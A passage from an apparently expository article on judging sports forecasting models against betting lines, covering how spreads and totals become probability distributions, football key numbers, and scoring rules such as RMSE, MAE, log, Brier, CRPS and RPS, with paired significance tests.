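Suppose the Lakers, with an implied score of 107.5 to 103, lose 99 to 103. The actual margin is -4 instead of 4.5 and the combined score is 202 instead of 210.5, so both residuals are -8.5. The probability is

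1/(π × 10.95 × 16.73) × exp(-½[0.60 + 0.26]) = 0.0011,

or about one in 900. Adams and colleagues had no such number for the bookmakers, and anyone with a file of old lines and results can now produce one.

There is good evidence that basketball scores are normally distributed around the scores implied by the spread and total. Winner (2025), in *WNBA Team Points*, compared 6,118 team scores from the US women's professional league with these implied scores. The residuals averaged 0.08 points, with a standard deviation of 10.08, and a normality test did not reject the normal distribution. The raw scores were slightly skewed. MAFL Online's *Visualising Team Scores* reports a similar tail of high scores in Australian football and suggests a lognormal or negative binomial distribution for the two teams' scores. But raw scores can be skewed because they mix strong and weak teams, so residuals are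 the better test.

Soccer and baseball forecasts don't need this step, because the scoring rates that a researcher finds from the prices already define a distribution.

### Estimating the width from earlier games

The researcher should estimate *s*ₘ and *s*ₜ only from games played before the ones in the test. A test on the 2020 season, for example, would use residuals from 2019 and earlier. Using residuals from the test games would fit the benchmark to results that no forecaster could have known, making it look better than it was.

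One NFL season is barely enough to estimate the standard deviation of margins around the spread, because the estimate has a standard error of about 0.6 points. Ten seasons reduce this to 0.2. An error of 0.6 points changes a 7-point favourite's chance of winning by about one percentage point. Fitting the forecast to the same games used to score it would therefore do little harm with only two numbers to estimate, but it could do a lot with a table of dozens of margin frequencies.

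The residuals should also come from the same type of forecast they are applied to. Opening-line residuals should be used for opening lines, and a model's own residuals for its point forecasts. Applying the market's 13.4 to a less accurate model's predictions will make that model overconfident.

### Why football margins pile up on 3 and 7

NFL games often end with a margin of 3 or 7, which bettors call key numbers, because a field goal is worth three points and a touchdown usually seven with the extra kick. *Scorigami* (Moyer, Railey and colleagues, 2024) reports that 14.7% of games from 2015 to 2023 ended with a margin of exactly 3 and 8.9% with a margin of exactly 7. A normal curve with the mean and standard deviation of NFL margins gives about 5.3% and 4.8%.

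Ties, by contrast, are rarer than the normal curve predicts. Only nine games ended level in those nine seasons, about 0.4% instead of the predicted 2.7% or so. Games that are level after 60 minutes go to overtime, and most of them then end with a margin of 3 or 6. By Moyer and colleagues' count, overtime produced 87 of the three-point margins, roughly a quarter.

Building the score from touchdowns and field goals doesn't solve the problem by itself. Moyer and colleagues drew each team's scoring plays from independent Poisson distributions, and only 7.7% of the simulated games were decided by 3 points and 5.7% by 7. The average margin was 13.3 points, compared with 11.1 in real games. That model had no differences between teams and no change in tactics when a team fell behind. A second version, which let scoring rates change during the game and gave the trailing team a larger share of the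 scoring, lowered the average margin to 11.25 points.

How much the key numbers matter depends on the forecast. They have little effect on the chance of winning, because that chance is the total probability of all positive margins, and the extra probability at 3 comes mostly from nearby margins. In Everson's 768 games, a normal curve with the overall mean and standard deviation gave the home team a 56% chance of winning, and home teams won 56.25% of them.

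Common margins such as 3 matter a lot for the chance of covering. For a 3-point favourite, Inpredictable's *NFL Scoring Margin Distributions* gives a 45.4% chance of covering, a 9.3% chance of a push and a 45.4% chance of failing to cover. A normal curve gives a push a 3% chance. If the spread moves from -3 to -2.5, every game that would have been a push becomes a win for the favourite's backers, and the chance of covering rises to 54.6%, compared with 51.5% under the normal curve. That error of about three percentage points makes the normal curve a poor benchmark, because a good model's success rate against the spread may be only one or two points above 50%.

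### Margin tables for football

The most direct alternative is to count past results. *Beating the House* (2019) estimates a team's chance of winning as the share of past teams with the same spread that won, using results going back to 1990. This method assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it is noisy. A group of 180 games gives a win rate with a standard error of almost four percentage points, while one extra point of spread raises the true chance by only about three, so 5-point favourites can easily seem to win less often than 4-point favourites. Fitting a smooth curve through the groups fixes this. *Converting NFL Point Spreads into Probabilities*, a 2020 teaching case, has students fit a straight line and then a logistic curve.

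For the full margin, Inpredictable fitted an ordered logistic regression, which estimates the probability that the margin is at or below each possible value. Each value has its own threshold, so the distribution keeps its peaks at common margins, and the spread raises or lowers the probabilities at all values together. The median of each distribution equals the spread.

Sides and colleagues build a similar table for college football from a normal curve in three steps:

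1. They compare how often each margin occurred between 1980 and 2014 with its frequency under a normal curve centred on zero. A margin of 3 occurred in 9.6% of games, and the curve gives 3.6%, so 3 gets a multiplier of 2.7. The multiplier is 2.1 for a margin of 7, 0.7 for a margin of 5, and zero for a tie.
2. For a particular game, they centre a normal curve with a standard deviation of 15 on the predicted margin, and multiply the probability of each whole-number margin by its multiplier.
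3. They rescale the results so that they add up to one.

Sides and colleagues use Baylor's game against Texas in October 2021 as an example. A rating system favoured Baylor by 2.9 points, and the closing spread was 2.5. The plain normal curve gives Baylor a 51.1% chance of covering, and the adjusted curve gives 53.2% because it assigns much more probability to a win by exactly 3. The method has not yet been properly tested, since they left the comparison with actual results to later work.

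When this method is centred on the betting line, forecasters should check that half the probability still falls on each side, because the multipliers can change that split. nfelo's *Margin Probabilities from NFL Spreads* (2020) enforces an even split in a similar model. It also gives more probability to narrow losses by the favourite, because a normal curve underestimates how often they happen.

These tables go out of date when the rules change. Before the 2015 season, the NFL moved the extra-point kick back from the 2-yard line to the 15-yard line. Moyer and colleagues report that the success rate fell from 99.3% in 2014 to 94.2% in 2019, and teams began to try for two points more often. A table based mostly on games from the 1990s will therefore give somewhat wrong weights for recent seasons.

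### The standard deviation implied by two prices

So far, every game in a league has had the same standard deviation. Polson and Stern (2015), in *The implied volatility of a sports game*, let it vary by treating the spread and the moneyline as two pieces of information about the same game. The spread gives the predicted margin *m*, and the moneyline gives the probability of winning *p* after the vig is removed. Since *p* = Φ(*m*/*s*), the standard deviation that makes them agree is

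*s* = *m*/Φ⁻¹(*p*).

Polson and Stern call the standard deviation implied by the point spread and moneyline the "implied volatility", after a similar calculation that traders use for stock options. In the 2013 Super Bowl, for example, Baltimore was a 4-point underdog against San Francisco, and the moneyline was -175 for San Francisco and +155 for Baltimore. From these they calculated an implied standard deviation of 10.6 points, far below the usual 14. An earlier draft, Polson and Stern (2014), calls this historically low and suggests that a competitive game might be less variable than usual.

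The low figure comes from an arithmetic error. Both versions give San Francisco's implied probability, 175/275, as 0.686, but it is 0.636. Correcting this raises Baltimore's chance from 0.353 to 0.378 and makes the implied standard deviation 4/0.311 = 12.9 points, which is ordinary for the NFL. The draft also reports that bettors on the exchange TradeSports initially gave Baltimore a 38% chance, which agrees with the corrected figure.

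The standard deviation implied by a spread and a win probability is sensitive to small errors in the probability, especially when the spread is small. If the true standard deviation is 13.4 points, an error of up to one percentage point in either direction gives an implied value between 10.9 and 17.3 for a 1.5-point favourite, and between 12.8 and 14.0 for a 10-point favourite. When the spread is zero, the formula gives no answer, because each team has a 50% chance of winning whatever the standard deviation. The result also depends on how the vig is removed. For Whelan's Orlando game, with a spread of 7.5, the implied standard deviation is 13.3 points with the proportional method and 12.4 with the method of Goto and colleagues.

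Implied standard deviations are therefore more useful when averaged over many games than for a single game. For example, they can help show whether high-scoring games have more variable margins. MAFL Online's *Same Head-to-Head Prices, Different Lines* raised this possibility because some Australian football games had identical moneylines but different handicaps. In simulations, the margin's standard deviation was at most 32 points when the expected total was under 145, and at least 36 when it was 195 or more.

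Matter of Stats later checked this against bookmakers' closing prices for 2,167 games. A team expected to win by 40 points had an 88% chance of winning when the expected total was 145 points and 85.5% when it was 186. Those probabilities imply standard deviations of about 34 and 38 points. The chance of winning is lower at the higher total because luck can affect the result more when there is more scoring, and a 40-point expected margin is a smaller share of a larger total.

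Bookmakers set these prices as if the variance grows with the total, but game results would be stronger evidence that it does. The effect is small in any case. If NFL standard deviations grew with the square root of the total, a 7-point favourite would have a 71% chance of winning in a game with a total of 37 and 69% in one with a total of 49. A researcher can use one standard deviation for the whole league in a first comparison, then check whether the residuals are larger in games with high totals.

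### When to use the moneyline itself

The moneyline is the best benchmark for forecasts of only who will win, because bookmakers price exactly that event. It needs no assumption about the distribution's shape or standard deviation. *How often does the best team win?* (2017) uses closing moneylines as the market's probabilities for the four major North American leagues. In baseball and hockey there is little alternative to the moneyline, since the spread is nearly always 1.5.

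The spread is a better source than the moneyline for many older data sets, which have no moneylines, and for very strong favourites. A very strong favourite's moneyline probability depends heavily on how the researcher removes the vig, and some bookmakers have a minimum price. MAFL Online notes that the Australian bookmaker TAB never pays less than $1.01, which leaves too little room for its usual margin on a favourite of more than nine goals (54 points). Forecasts of the whole score also need the spread and total, because the moneyline doesn't indicate how many points the teams will score.

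Researchers who have both a point spread and a moneyline should compare the win probabilities they give. For the 2013 Super Bowl, the 4-point spread and a standard deviation of 13.4 give San Francisco a 61.7% chance of winning, and the moneyline gives 61.9% with the proportional method.

In Whelan's Orlando game, the 7.5-point favourite should win 75% of the time according to the NBA standard deviation of 11 points from the table above, but the moneyline implies 71% to 73%. The most likely explanation is that the standard deviation is too small, since it comes from a model published in 2010 and the game is much more recent. If the same gap appears in most games, the researcher should re-estimate the standard deviation from newer residuals.

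Gaps in individual games have other causes. The spread and the moneyline may come from different times or different bookmakers, or the researcher may have ignored uneven prices on the two sides of the spread. Rounding can also cause small gaps, since bookmakers post spreads in half-point steps and half a point is worth about 1.5 percentage points of win probability in the NFL. As a rough rule, a gap of more than three percentage points in an NFL game with a modest favourite is worth checking for a data error before looking for a deeper reason.

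Whichever version a researcher uses, it should be the same for every model in the comparison. If a model's win probabilities are more accurate than those from the normal curve but less accurate than those from the moneyline, its advantage over the curve reflects a weakness in the conversion, and the market's forecast was still better.

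## Comparing winner accuracy and score error

Researchers can turn the lines into a predicted winner, a predicted score and a probability distribution, then compare each with a model's forecast. A model can do better than the lines on one measure and worse on another, because each measure evaluates a different part of the forecast. Adams and colleagues' study of NBA games from 2002 to 2009 is a useful example because it used all three kinds of measure.

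### The model and the rolling test

The model adapts probabilistic matrix factorisation, a method best known from film recommendations. For basketball, the scores form a grid with a row and a column for each team, and each cell holds the points the row team scored against the column team. Each team has a few hidden numbers for its offence and a few for its defence, fitted to reproduce past scores. To predict a team's score, the model multiplies each of its offence numbers by the opponent's matching defence number and adds up the products. With one hidden number each, an offence of 10.5 against a defence of 10 gives 105 points.

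The basic method keeps the hidden numbers fixed, so it treats a team as equally good in April and November, and at home and away. Adams and colleagues let the numbers change smoothly with the date and differ between home and away games. They also estimated how many weeks of ordinary change the 28-week summer break was equivalent to, and usually found it was fewer than 28. Their forecast for a game is a joint distribution over the two teams' scores, calculated by averaging 1,000 bivariate normal distributions with slightly different parameters.

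They divided each of the eight seasons into four-week blocks and predicted each block using only earlier games, retraining the model before each new block. For example, the forecasts for February 2005 used results up to January 2005. One small leak was that they fitted the settings that control how fast teams change on games from 2002 to 2004, then reused them for the whole test. This could only help the model in the early seasons.

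The design also puts the model at a disadvantage. By the end of a block, its newest result is almost four weeks old, while the bookmakers have seen last night's games. The bookmakers also know about injuries and referees, which aren't among the model's inputs. So the gap between the model and the bookmakers reflects differences in information as well as the quality of the method.

Adams and colleagues tried four versions of the model, each with one to five hidden numbers, for a total of twenty variants. The table gives each version's best result on each measure.

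| Forecast | Wrong winner | Score RMSE | Average log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic method | 38.2% | 16.59 | -7.646 |
| With the date | 36.5% | 16.33 | -7.613 |
| With home or away | 35.6% | 16.25 | -7.612 |
| With both | 34.0% | 16.07 | -7.580 |
| Betting lines | 30.9% | 14.95 | none |

The best version's figure for winners comes from the variant with five hidden numbers, its RMSE from the variant with four, and its log score from the variant with three. Picking the best of several variants after seeing the results makes a model look slightly better than it is. This did not affect the ranking here, because the lines beat all twenty variants on both winners and RMSE in every season.

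### What winner accuracy leaves out

Winner accuracy is the share of games in which the predicted winner won. It is 69.1% for the lines and 66.0% for the best variant. The measure is easy to understand and works for any forecaster, including one who only names a winner. But it ignores the size of the spread.

If NBA margins vary around the spread with a standard deviation of 11.6 points, a 1-point favourite wins 53% of the time and a 15-point favourite 90%, but winner accuracy gives the same credit for correctly picking either one. A model that turned every 15-point favourite into a 1-point favourite would keep its winner accuracy. If the line favours the Lakers by 1 and a model favours the Cavaliers by 1, the forecasts differ by only 2 points, but winner accuracy counts one as right and the other as wrong.

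A home spread of zero does not pick a winner. The researcher can treat the game like a push or look at the prices, which may slightly favour one team. Tied games raise the same problem in American football. Stekler and colleagues note that David Harville's study of the 1971 to 1977 NFL seasons counted a tie as half a correct pick. They suggest this is one reason the market's success rate was 72% in that study, compared with about 65% in later ones.

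Winner accuracy also depends heavily on how evenly matched the teams are. A forecaster who knew every team's exact chance of winning would still be wrong whenever an underdog won, which would happen more often in a season with many close games. The lines' error rate in the NBA data ranged from 29.4% in 2009 to 33.3% in 2006, but this variation may not reflect changes in the bookmakers' skill.

Winner accuracy can also make a weak model look as good as the lines. In the 2009 season, which was still in progress when the study ended, the simplest variant with home and away information picked the wrong winner in 29.5% of games, compared with 29.4% for the lines. Its score RMSE was 16.70, compared with 15.49 for the lines.

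All of the difference in accuracy between the model and the line comes from games in which they pick different teams, so it helps to count those games. If they disagree in 15% of games, a gap of 3.1 percentage points means that the line was right in about 60% of the disagreements and the model in about 40%. Nearly any model can pick 15-point favourites, and according to *Wages of wins* (2017), a model with unimpressive overall accuracy can still be attractive for betting if it does well in evenly matched games and finds underdogs that win.

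### Reading the error in points

To compute the RMSE in the table, Adams and colleagues added the squared errors of the home and away scores for each game, averaged these sums over all games, and took the square root. Dividing by √2 gives the RMSE for one team's score, which is 14.95/√2 = 10.6 points for the lines and 11.4 for the best variant.

This matters when comparing papers. If another study averaged over single team scores and reported an RMSE of 11.2, its model might appear to beat the lines, which had an RMSE of 14.95, but it would actually be worse.

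The score error also combines the errors in the margin and the total. With the model's typical correlation of 0.4 between the two teams' errors, the same lines have four different RMSEs:

| Quantity | RMSE of the lines |
|---|---|
| Both team scores together | 14.95 |
| One team's score | 10.6 |
| Winning margin | 11.6 |
| Combined score | 17.7 |

With this correlation, 70% of the squared score error in basketball comes from the total and 30% from the margin. A model could therefore forecast margins better than the spread does and still have a higher score RMSE than the lines, so it is best to report margin and total errors separately.

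Most of the error is chance, whichever version a researcher uses. Baseball is similar: *Assessing win strength in MLB win prediction models* (2025) found that the models' win probabilities explained only about a tenth of the variation in the margin. Large differences in skill therefore look small in an RMSE. The best variant's RMSE is only 7% higher than the lines', but squared errors add, and

√[(16.07² - 14.95²)/2] = 4.2.

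If the model's departures from the lines are unrelated to the lines' own errors, its predicted team scores differ from the implied scores by about 4 points in a typical game. This is a large difference, since an ordinary spread in the league is 4.5 points.

Squaring also gives a few unusual games a lot of weight. Football Perspective describes a 2010 NFL game in which the Raiders, 7-point underdogs in Denver, won by 45. The spread missed by 52 points, about five times the average miss, but the squared error was about fifteen times the average squared error. Mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the miss, is less sensitive to such games.

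### A median judged as a mean

A better reason to use MAE for betting lines is that they are close to the median of the distribution of possible results. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* explains that the median gives the lowest expected absolute error, while the mean gives the lowest expected squared error. RMSE therefore rewards forecasts of the mean, which betting lines aren't set to predict.

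In the earlier example of five equally likely combined scores (200, 205, 210, 215 and 240), an accurate line was the median, 210. A model that knows exactly the same distribution might forecast the mean, 214:

| Forecast | RMSE | MAE |
|---|---|---|
| 210 (median) | 14.5 | 10.0 |
| 214 (mean) | 13.9 | 10.8 |

The model wins on RMSE and the line wins on MAE, although neither has any information that the other lacks.

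The paper simulates an extreme case of this mismatch. Three forecasters predict a volatile asset price on 100,000 days. The first, an expert, knows the process that generates the price and always forecasts the true mean. The second always forecasts 5, and the third always forecasts 0.05. The third has a lower MAE than the expert, 0.96 against 0.97, because the price is usually far below its mean. If the expert knows that forecasts will be scored by MAE, he can forecast the median instead, which lowers his MAE to 0.86.

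Sports scores are much less skewed than that. In the NFL, the 0.63-point gap between the average combined score and the average total adds only about 0.015 points to the RMSE of the totals. The mismatch may explain why a model beats the lines on RMSE by a few hundredths of a point while losing on MAE, but a large gap has some other cause.

Like winner accuracy, RMSE and MAE don't test how uncertain a forecast claims to be. If two models both predict 107.5 points for the Lakers, one with a standard deviation of 3 and the other with 10.6, and the Lakers score 99, both models have an error of 8.5 points. But that score was very unlikely under the first model and ordinary under the second. To tell the models apart, a researcher has to score their probabilities.

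### Filling in the missing log score

The log score is the logarithm of the probability that a forecast gave to what happened, so higher is better. For the Lakers' 99 points, the overconfident model scores -6.0 and the other model scores -3.6. Scores are usually averaged over all games. The study's averages for the NBA games are as low as -7.6 because they use the probability of the exact pair of team scores.

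The lines' RMSE is enough for a good estimate of the log score that is missing from the table. Put a bivariate normal curve around the implied score, as before. If its variance *σ*² and correlation *ρ* match the actual errors, the average log score is

-log(2π) - log *σ*² - ½ log(1 - *ρ*²) - 1.

The last term is the average penalty for the distance between the forecast and the result. The variance follows from the published RMSE, *σ*² = 14.95²/2 = 111.8, and *ρ* can be the study's typical value of 0.4. This gives

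-1.838 - 4.716 + 0.087 - 1 = -7.47.

The best variant of the model scored -7.58, which is 0.11 worse than the lines. Since e^0.11 is about 1.12, the lines gave the actual score about 12% more probability than the model did in a typical game, or roughly one in 1,750 instead of one in 1,960. The lines' lead over the best variant is also larger than that variant's 0.066 lead over the basic method.

The formula can be checked by applying it to the model itself, whose actual log score is known. The variant with the best log score had an RMSE of 16.10, which the formula converts to a log score of -7.62. The actual score was -7.58, so the formula's estimate is slightly too low, at least for this model. Its estimate of -7.47 for the betting lines may also be too low.

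The estimate has two weaknesses. The first, which matters very little, is that it uses the variance of the same games it scores. The lines' RMSE was stable enough that using the previous season's variance instead would have worsened the result by no more than 0.004 in any season.

The borrowed correlation is more important, because the lines' errors may not have the same correlation as the model's. If the correlation were 0.3, the lines' score would be -7.51. With *ρ* set to zero, the average log score depends only on the RMSE and comes to -7.55, which is still better than the model's. The lines therefore have the better log score too, although the size of the lead is uncertain. Adams and colleagues published their code and data, which should make an exact calculation easier.

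### Scoring win probabilities

The log score and the Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities) are the two usual ways to score forecasts of who will win. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) calls the Brier score the most common measure for yes-or-no questions.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating the probabilities he believes. Suppose he thinks the Lakers have a 70% chance. If he says 70%, his expected squared error is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If he exaggerates and says 90%, it rises to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. His winner accuracy is the same in both cases, because he picks the Lakers either way.

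The two rules differ most for confident forecasts. A forecaster who says 99% and is wrong gets a squared error of 0.98, close to the maximum of 1, and a log score of -4.6. If he says 100%, his squared error is 1 and his log score is minus infinity, which later forecasts can't offset. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a soccer prediction tournament at the University of York that switched to log scores after 2014. Some players gambled on certainties near the end and finished with minus infinity. The same can happen to an AI system that rounds its probabilities to 0% or 100%. A researcher should decide before the test how to treat such answers, for example by moving them to 1% and 99%, and report how many there were.

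When there are three possible outcomes, as in soccer, the Brier score can rate a forecast worse even though it gave the actual result a higher probability. MacKay compares two forecasts for a match that Brazil wins. One gives 50% to a win, 30% to a draw and 20% to a loss, and the other gives 55%, 45% and 0%. The second has a slightly worse Brier score (0.20 against 0.19, where lower is better) because it put all its remaining probability on one wrong outcome. The log score depends only on the probability given to the actual result, so the second forecast does better. This problem doesn't arise when there are only two outcomes.

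Both scores have to be averaged, because counting the games in which the model had a better score than the market can favor the worse forecast. Suppose that the market gives a group of home teams a 60% chance and that 60% is exactly right. A model that always gives 61% has the better score whenever the home team wins, which is in 60% of the games, but its average score is worse. MacKay gives the general rule that most nonlinear functions of a proper score are not proper.

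Calibration is a useful diagnostic but can't replace a scoring rule. *Evaluating real-time probabilistic forecasts with application to National Basketball Association outcome prediction* (2020) included a naive model that gave every home team the league's home win rate over the previous ten years. The model was well calibrated, even though it gave the best and worst teams the same chance of winning at home.

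MacKay splits the Brier score into parts that explain this. With the sign set so that lower is better,

Brier score = uncertainty - resolution + reliability.

Uncertainty is *f*(1 - *f*), where *f* is the share of games that home teams win, and no forecaster can change it. Reliability measures how far the forecasts are from the actual win rates, so it is zero for a perfectly calibrated forecaster. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separate games with high win rates from games with low ones. If half of the home teams have an 80% chance of winning and half have a 40% chance, the naive model gives every home team a 60% chance and scores 0.24. A forecaster who knows each team's group scores 0.20, and because both are perfectly calibrated, the difference comes entirely from resolution.

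The same trade-off appears when researchers train models. In *Forecasting NCAA Basketball Outcomes with Deep Learning* (2025), one model was best at ranking teams by their chance of winning, and another had the best-calibrated probabilities. The paper recommends the first for ordering teams and the second for competitions that use the log or Brier score. *Unlocking the Forecasting Economy* reports both scores for NBA prices on Polymarket, along with the average and largest calibration errors, which is a sensible set of measures.

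### Scoring a whole distribution of margins

The log score still works for a forecast distribution of the margin or the total, but it requires the probability that the forecast gave to the exact result. Many models only produce simulated games. *A Dimension-Reduced Multivariate Spatial Model for Extreme Events* (2025), a statistics paper, notes that the log score then requires fitting a smooth density to the simulations, and the score depends partly on the smoothing.

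The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) avoids this. For every possible margin *x*, it takes the forecast probability that the margin will be *x* or less, compares it with what happened (1 if the margin was *x* or less, 0 if not), and squares the difference. The CRPS is the sum of these squares over all *x*, or the integral if *x* is continuous. Lower is better, and the unit is points. With simulated margins, it is

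average distance from the simulations to the result - ½ × average distance between two simulations.

For example, suppose a model simulates home margins of 2, 5 and 11, and the home team wins by 4. The simulated margins differ from the actual margin by an average of 10/3 = 3.33, and from each other by an average of 4 (counting each simulation paired with itself), so the CRPS is 3.33 − 4/2 = 1.33.

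*CERBERUS* (2026), a paper on modelling clouds, notes that the CRPS of a single-number forecast equals its absolute error. This puts point forecasts and distributions on one scale, but comparing a model's CRPS with the spread's MAE can be misleading. Suppose that NFL margins follow a normal curve around the spread with a standard deviation of 13.4. The spread then has an MAE of 10.7, while a normal curve with the right width around the same spread has an average CRPS of 13.4/√π = 7.6. A model that only copied the spread and added this standard deviation would therefore appear almost 30% better than the spread. A fair comparison uses the CRPS of a distribution around the spread.

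The CRPS and the log score respond differently to the key numbers in football. In a game that ends with a margin of 3, raising the forecast probability of that margin from the normal curve's 5% to the true figure of almost 15% improves the log score by about 1. It barely changes the CRPS, because moving probability from margins of 2 and 4 to a margin of 3 hardly changes the cumulative probabilities. The log score is therefore more informative for forecasts of pushes or of covering a spread of -3. The CRPS penalizes a model less for having a crude shape if its location and width are right.

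The energy score is the equivalent of the CRPS for two team scores at once. It replaces the distance between two margins with the straight-line distance between two pairs of scores. If a forecast gives a single predicted score of 107.5 to 103 and the game ends 99 to 103, the energy score is 8.5.

### The dispute over soccer results

There is a separate debate about measures for soccer forecasts, because a match can end in a home win, a draw or an away win. Constantinou and Fenton, in *Solving the problem of inadequate scoring rules*, argued that these outcomes are ordered. If the home team leads by one goal, the visitors need one more goal for a draw and two for a win, so a draw is closer to a home win than an away win is. They concluded that a scoring rule should take this order into account and recommended the ranked probability score (RPS).

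The RPS is the three-outcome version of the CRPS. It adds up the probabilities in order, compares the running totals with those of the actual result, and averages the squared differences. Suppose a match ends in a home win, to which two forecasts both gave 60%. The first gave 30% to a draw and 10% to an away win, so its running totals are 0.6 and 0.9, and its RPS is (0.4² + 0.1²)/2 = 0.085. The second gave 10% to a draw and 30% to an away win, and its RPS is 0.125. The two forecasts get the same log score and the same Brier score. In five invented matches, only the RPS always gave the better score to the forecast that Constantinou and Fenton considered better.

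Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, rejects the test because a single result can't show which forecast was better. In one of the five matches, one forecast gives the home team a 100% chance of winning, the other gives it 90% with a 10% chance of a draw, and the home team wins. If the true chance was 90%, the second forecast was better regardless of the result. He also argues that a home win gives almost no information about how likely a draw was, so there is no reason to reward the probability placed on a draw. Someone who needs the chance that the home team avoids defeat should score that forecast separately.

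Wheatcroft then tested how quickly each rule finds the better forecaster. He converted the odds of more than 30,000 English matches into probabilities. He took one match's probabilities as the truth, drew a result from them, and picked similar probabilities from another match as the imperfect forecast. He repeated this for many matches and checked how often each rule gave the true probabilities a better average. The log score did best. When the imperfect forecasts were close to the truth, the Brier score came second and the RPS last. When they were further away, the Brier score and the RPS did not differ significantly.

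This is good evidence for the log score, but it was expected. When one of two forecasts is exactly right, comparing log scores is the same as comparing likelihoods, and statistical theory shows that this is the most efficient way to tell two known distributions apart. In practice both forecasts are wrong, and *Enforcing tail calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that different proper rules will then generally rank them differently. Wheatcroft leaves open which kinds of imperfect forecast score better under each rule.

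His argument still seems the stronger one for comparing a model with the odds. All three rules are proper, so they reward honest probabilities whether or not they account for the order of the outcomes, and the log score needs fewer matches. The RPS remains common, and *Pre-game paired-comparison modeling of professional League of Legends map outcomes* (2026) still calls it the conventional choice for ordered sports results. Reporting both takes almost no extra work. *A Probabilistic Model for Predicting Shot Success in Football* (2021) reports both for match results, and uses the log and Brier scores for whether a match has more than 2.5 goals. The dispute doesn't arise in basketball, because the RPS is identical to the Brier score when there are only two outcomes.

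### Which measures to report

The right measure depends on what the model forecasts, and the market's forecast has to be of the same type:

| The model gives | Compare it with | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Only a winner | The sign of the spread, or the moneyline favourite | Winner accuracy, and the record in games where the picks differ |
| A win probability | The moneyline without the vig | Log score and Brier score, with a calibration check |
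| One number for the margin or total | The spread or the total | MAE first, then RMSE |
| A pair of team scores | The implied score | MAE and RMSE of the margin and the total separately, and RMSE per team |
| A distribution for the margin or total | A distribution around the line | Log score and CRPS |
| A joint distribution of both scores | A bivariate normal curve around the implied score | Log score, and the energy score if the model only simulates games |
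| Win, draw and loss in soccer | The odds without the vig | Log score, with the RPS for comparison with older papers |

Winner accuracy is worth adding to every row because readers understand it and older studies report little else. It shouldn't be the basis for the comparison when a better measure is available.

Exact-score predictions are the hardest to judge. The University of Reading's *New journal article evaluating strange forecasts* describes a study of these predictions for English Premier League matches. An exact score also implies a more predictable result, such as a home win, and the competitions in the study judged forecasts on both the score and the result. If a chatbot predicts 2–1, a researcher can score the winner and the goal difference but can't tell how confident the chatbot was. Asking for the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss as well would show this.

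## Testing whether a model knows something the line does not

After scoring a model and the line on the same measure, a researcher still needs to know whether the difference between them would hold up on a different set of games, and whether the model contains any information that the line lacks. These questions need separate tests, because a model can be clearly less accurate than the line and still improve on it when the two are combined.

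### Comparing picks game by game

As before, only the games in which the model and the line pick different teams count. If there are *D* such games, and the line was right in *L* of them and the model in *M*, then

*z* = (*L* - *M*)/√*D*

measures the difference in standard errors. If the two were equally good, *z* would fall between -1.96 and 1.96 about 95% of the time. Statisticians call this McNemar's test.

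Suppose a model and the line pick different winners in 15% of games, and the line's true accuracy in picking winners is 3.1 percentage points higher than the model's, the gap in Adams and colleagues' NBA study. Over 9,500 games, or about eight NBA seasons, they would disagree in 1,425 games. The line would be right in about 860 of these and the model in about 565. This gives a *z* of 7.8, so the line's advantage would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

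Over one NFL regular season of 272 games, the same two forecasters would disagree in about 41 games. Typically, the line would be right in 25 of those and the model in 16, giving a *z* of 1.3. In about one season in ten, the model would pick more winners than the line. It takes about 1,200 games to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of this size.

An unpaired test, which treats 69.1% and 66.0% as if they came from different games, gives a *z* of 4.6 over the 9,500 games instead of the paired test's 7.8. It gets the direction right but discards most of the evidence.

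Tennis shows how easily the ranking of a model and the bookmakers can change in a small sample. At Wimbledon in 2025, the model in *Dynamic Graph-Based Forecasts of Bookmakers' Odds in Professional Tennis* picked 182 winners in 252 matches, and the bookmakers picked 176. Over seven major championships in 2024 and 2025, the bookmakers picked 1,249 winners in 1,684 matches, and the model picked 1,237. Neither difference was significant. The paper gives a p-value of 0.40 for the larger sample, meaning that two equally good forecasters would differ by at least that much 40% of the time. A paired test gives this value if the two disagreed in about 200 matches. At that rate of disagreement, reliably detecting a true gap of 0.7 percentage points would take about 18,000 matches, or 18 years of major championships.

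### Comparing errors game by game

Score errors need the same pairing. For each game, the researcher subtracts the line's squared error from the model's, averages these differences over all games, and divides the average by its standard error. The subtraction removes much of the luck, because a fumble that turns a 4-point win into a 10-point loss affects both errors.

Suppose a model's forecasts of NFL margins typically differ from the spread by 3 points, and that these departures are pure noise. The model's RMSE is then 13.73, compared with 13.40 for the spread. The difference in squared error averages 9 per game, with a standard deviation of about 81, so a researcher would need about 640 games for an 80% chance of detecting it. Treating the two sets of errors as unrelated would raise the standard deviation to 368 and the number of games needed to about 13,000.

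The paired bootstrap does the same job without assuming a formula for the standard error. The researcher draws games at random from the test set, with replacement, to make a new set of the same size. He calculates the difference between the two forecasts' scores on that set, then repeats both steps thousands of times. The middle 95% of the differences is a 95% confidence interval. Each draw must keep the model's and the line's forecasts for a game together to preserve the pairing. The method works for any average score, including the log score and the CRPS.

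Economists often use the Diebold–Mariano test instead, which divides the average difference by a standard error that allows for correlation between successive forecasts. Such correlation can arise in sport because a model that overrates a team in October may keep doing so for weeks. A researcher can allow for this in a bootstrap by drawing whole weeks instead of single games.

### How a less accurate model can add information

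Suppose the spread typically misses the true median margin by 2 points, a model misses it by 3, and luck in the game has a standard deviation of 13.25 points. The model is then worse, with an RMSE of 13.59 against the spread's 13.40. But if the two forecasts' misses are unrelated, averaging the forecasts cancels some of each. The best average gives the model a weight of 4/(4 + 9) = 31% and has an RMSE of 13.35, slightly better than the spread's.

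Another model could copy the spread and add random noise of 2.2 points. It would also miss the median by about 3 points, and RMSE couldn't distinguish the two models because it would be 13.59 for both. But the second model's best weight would be zero, because it contains only the spread and noise.

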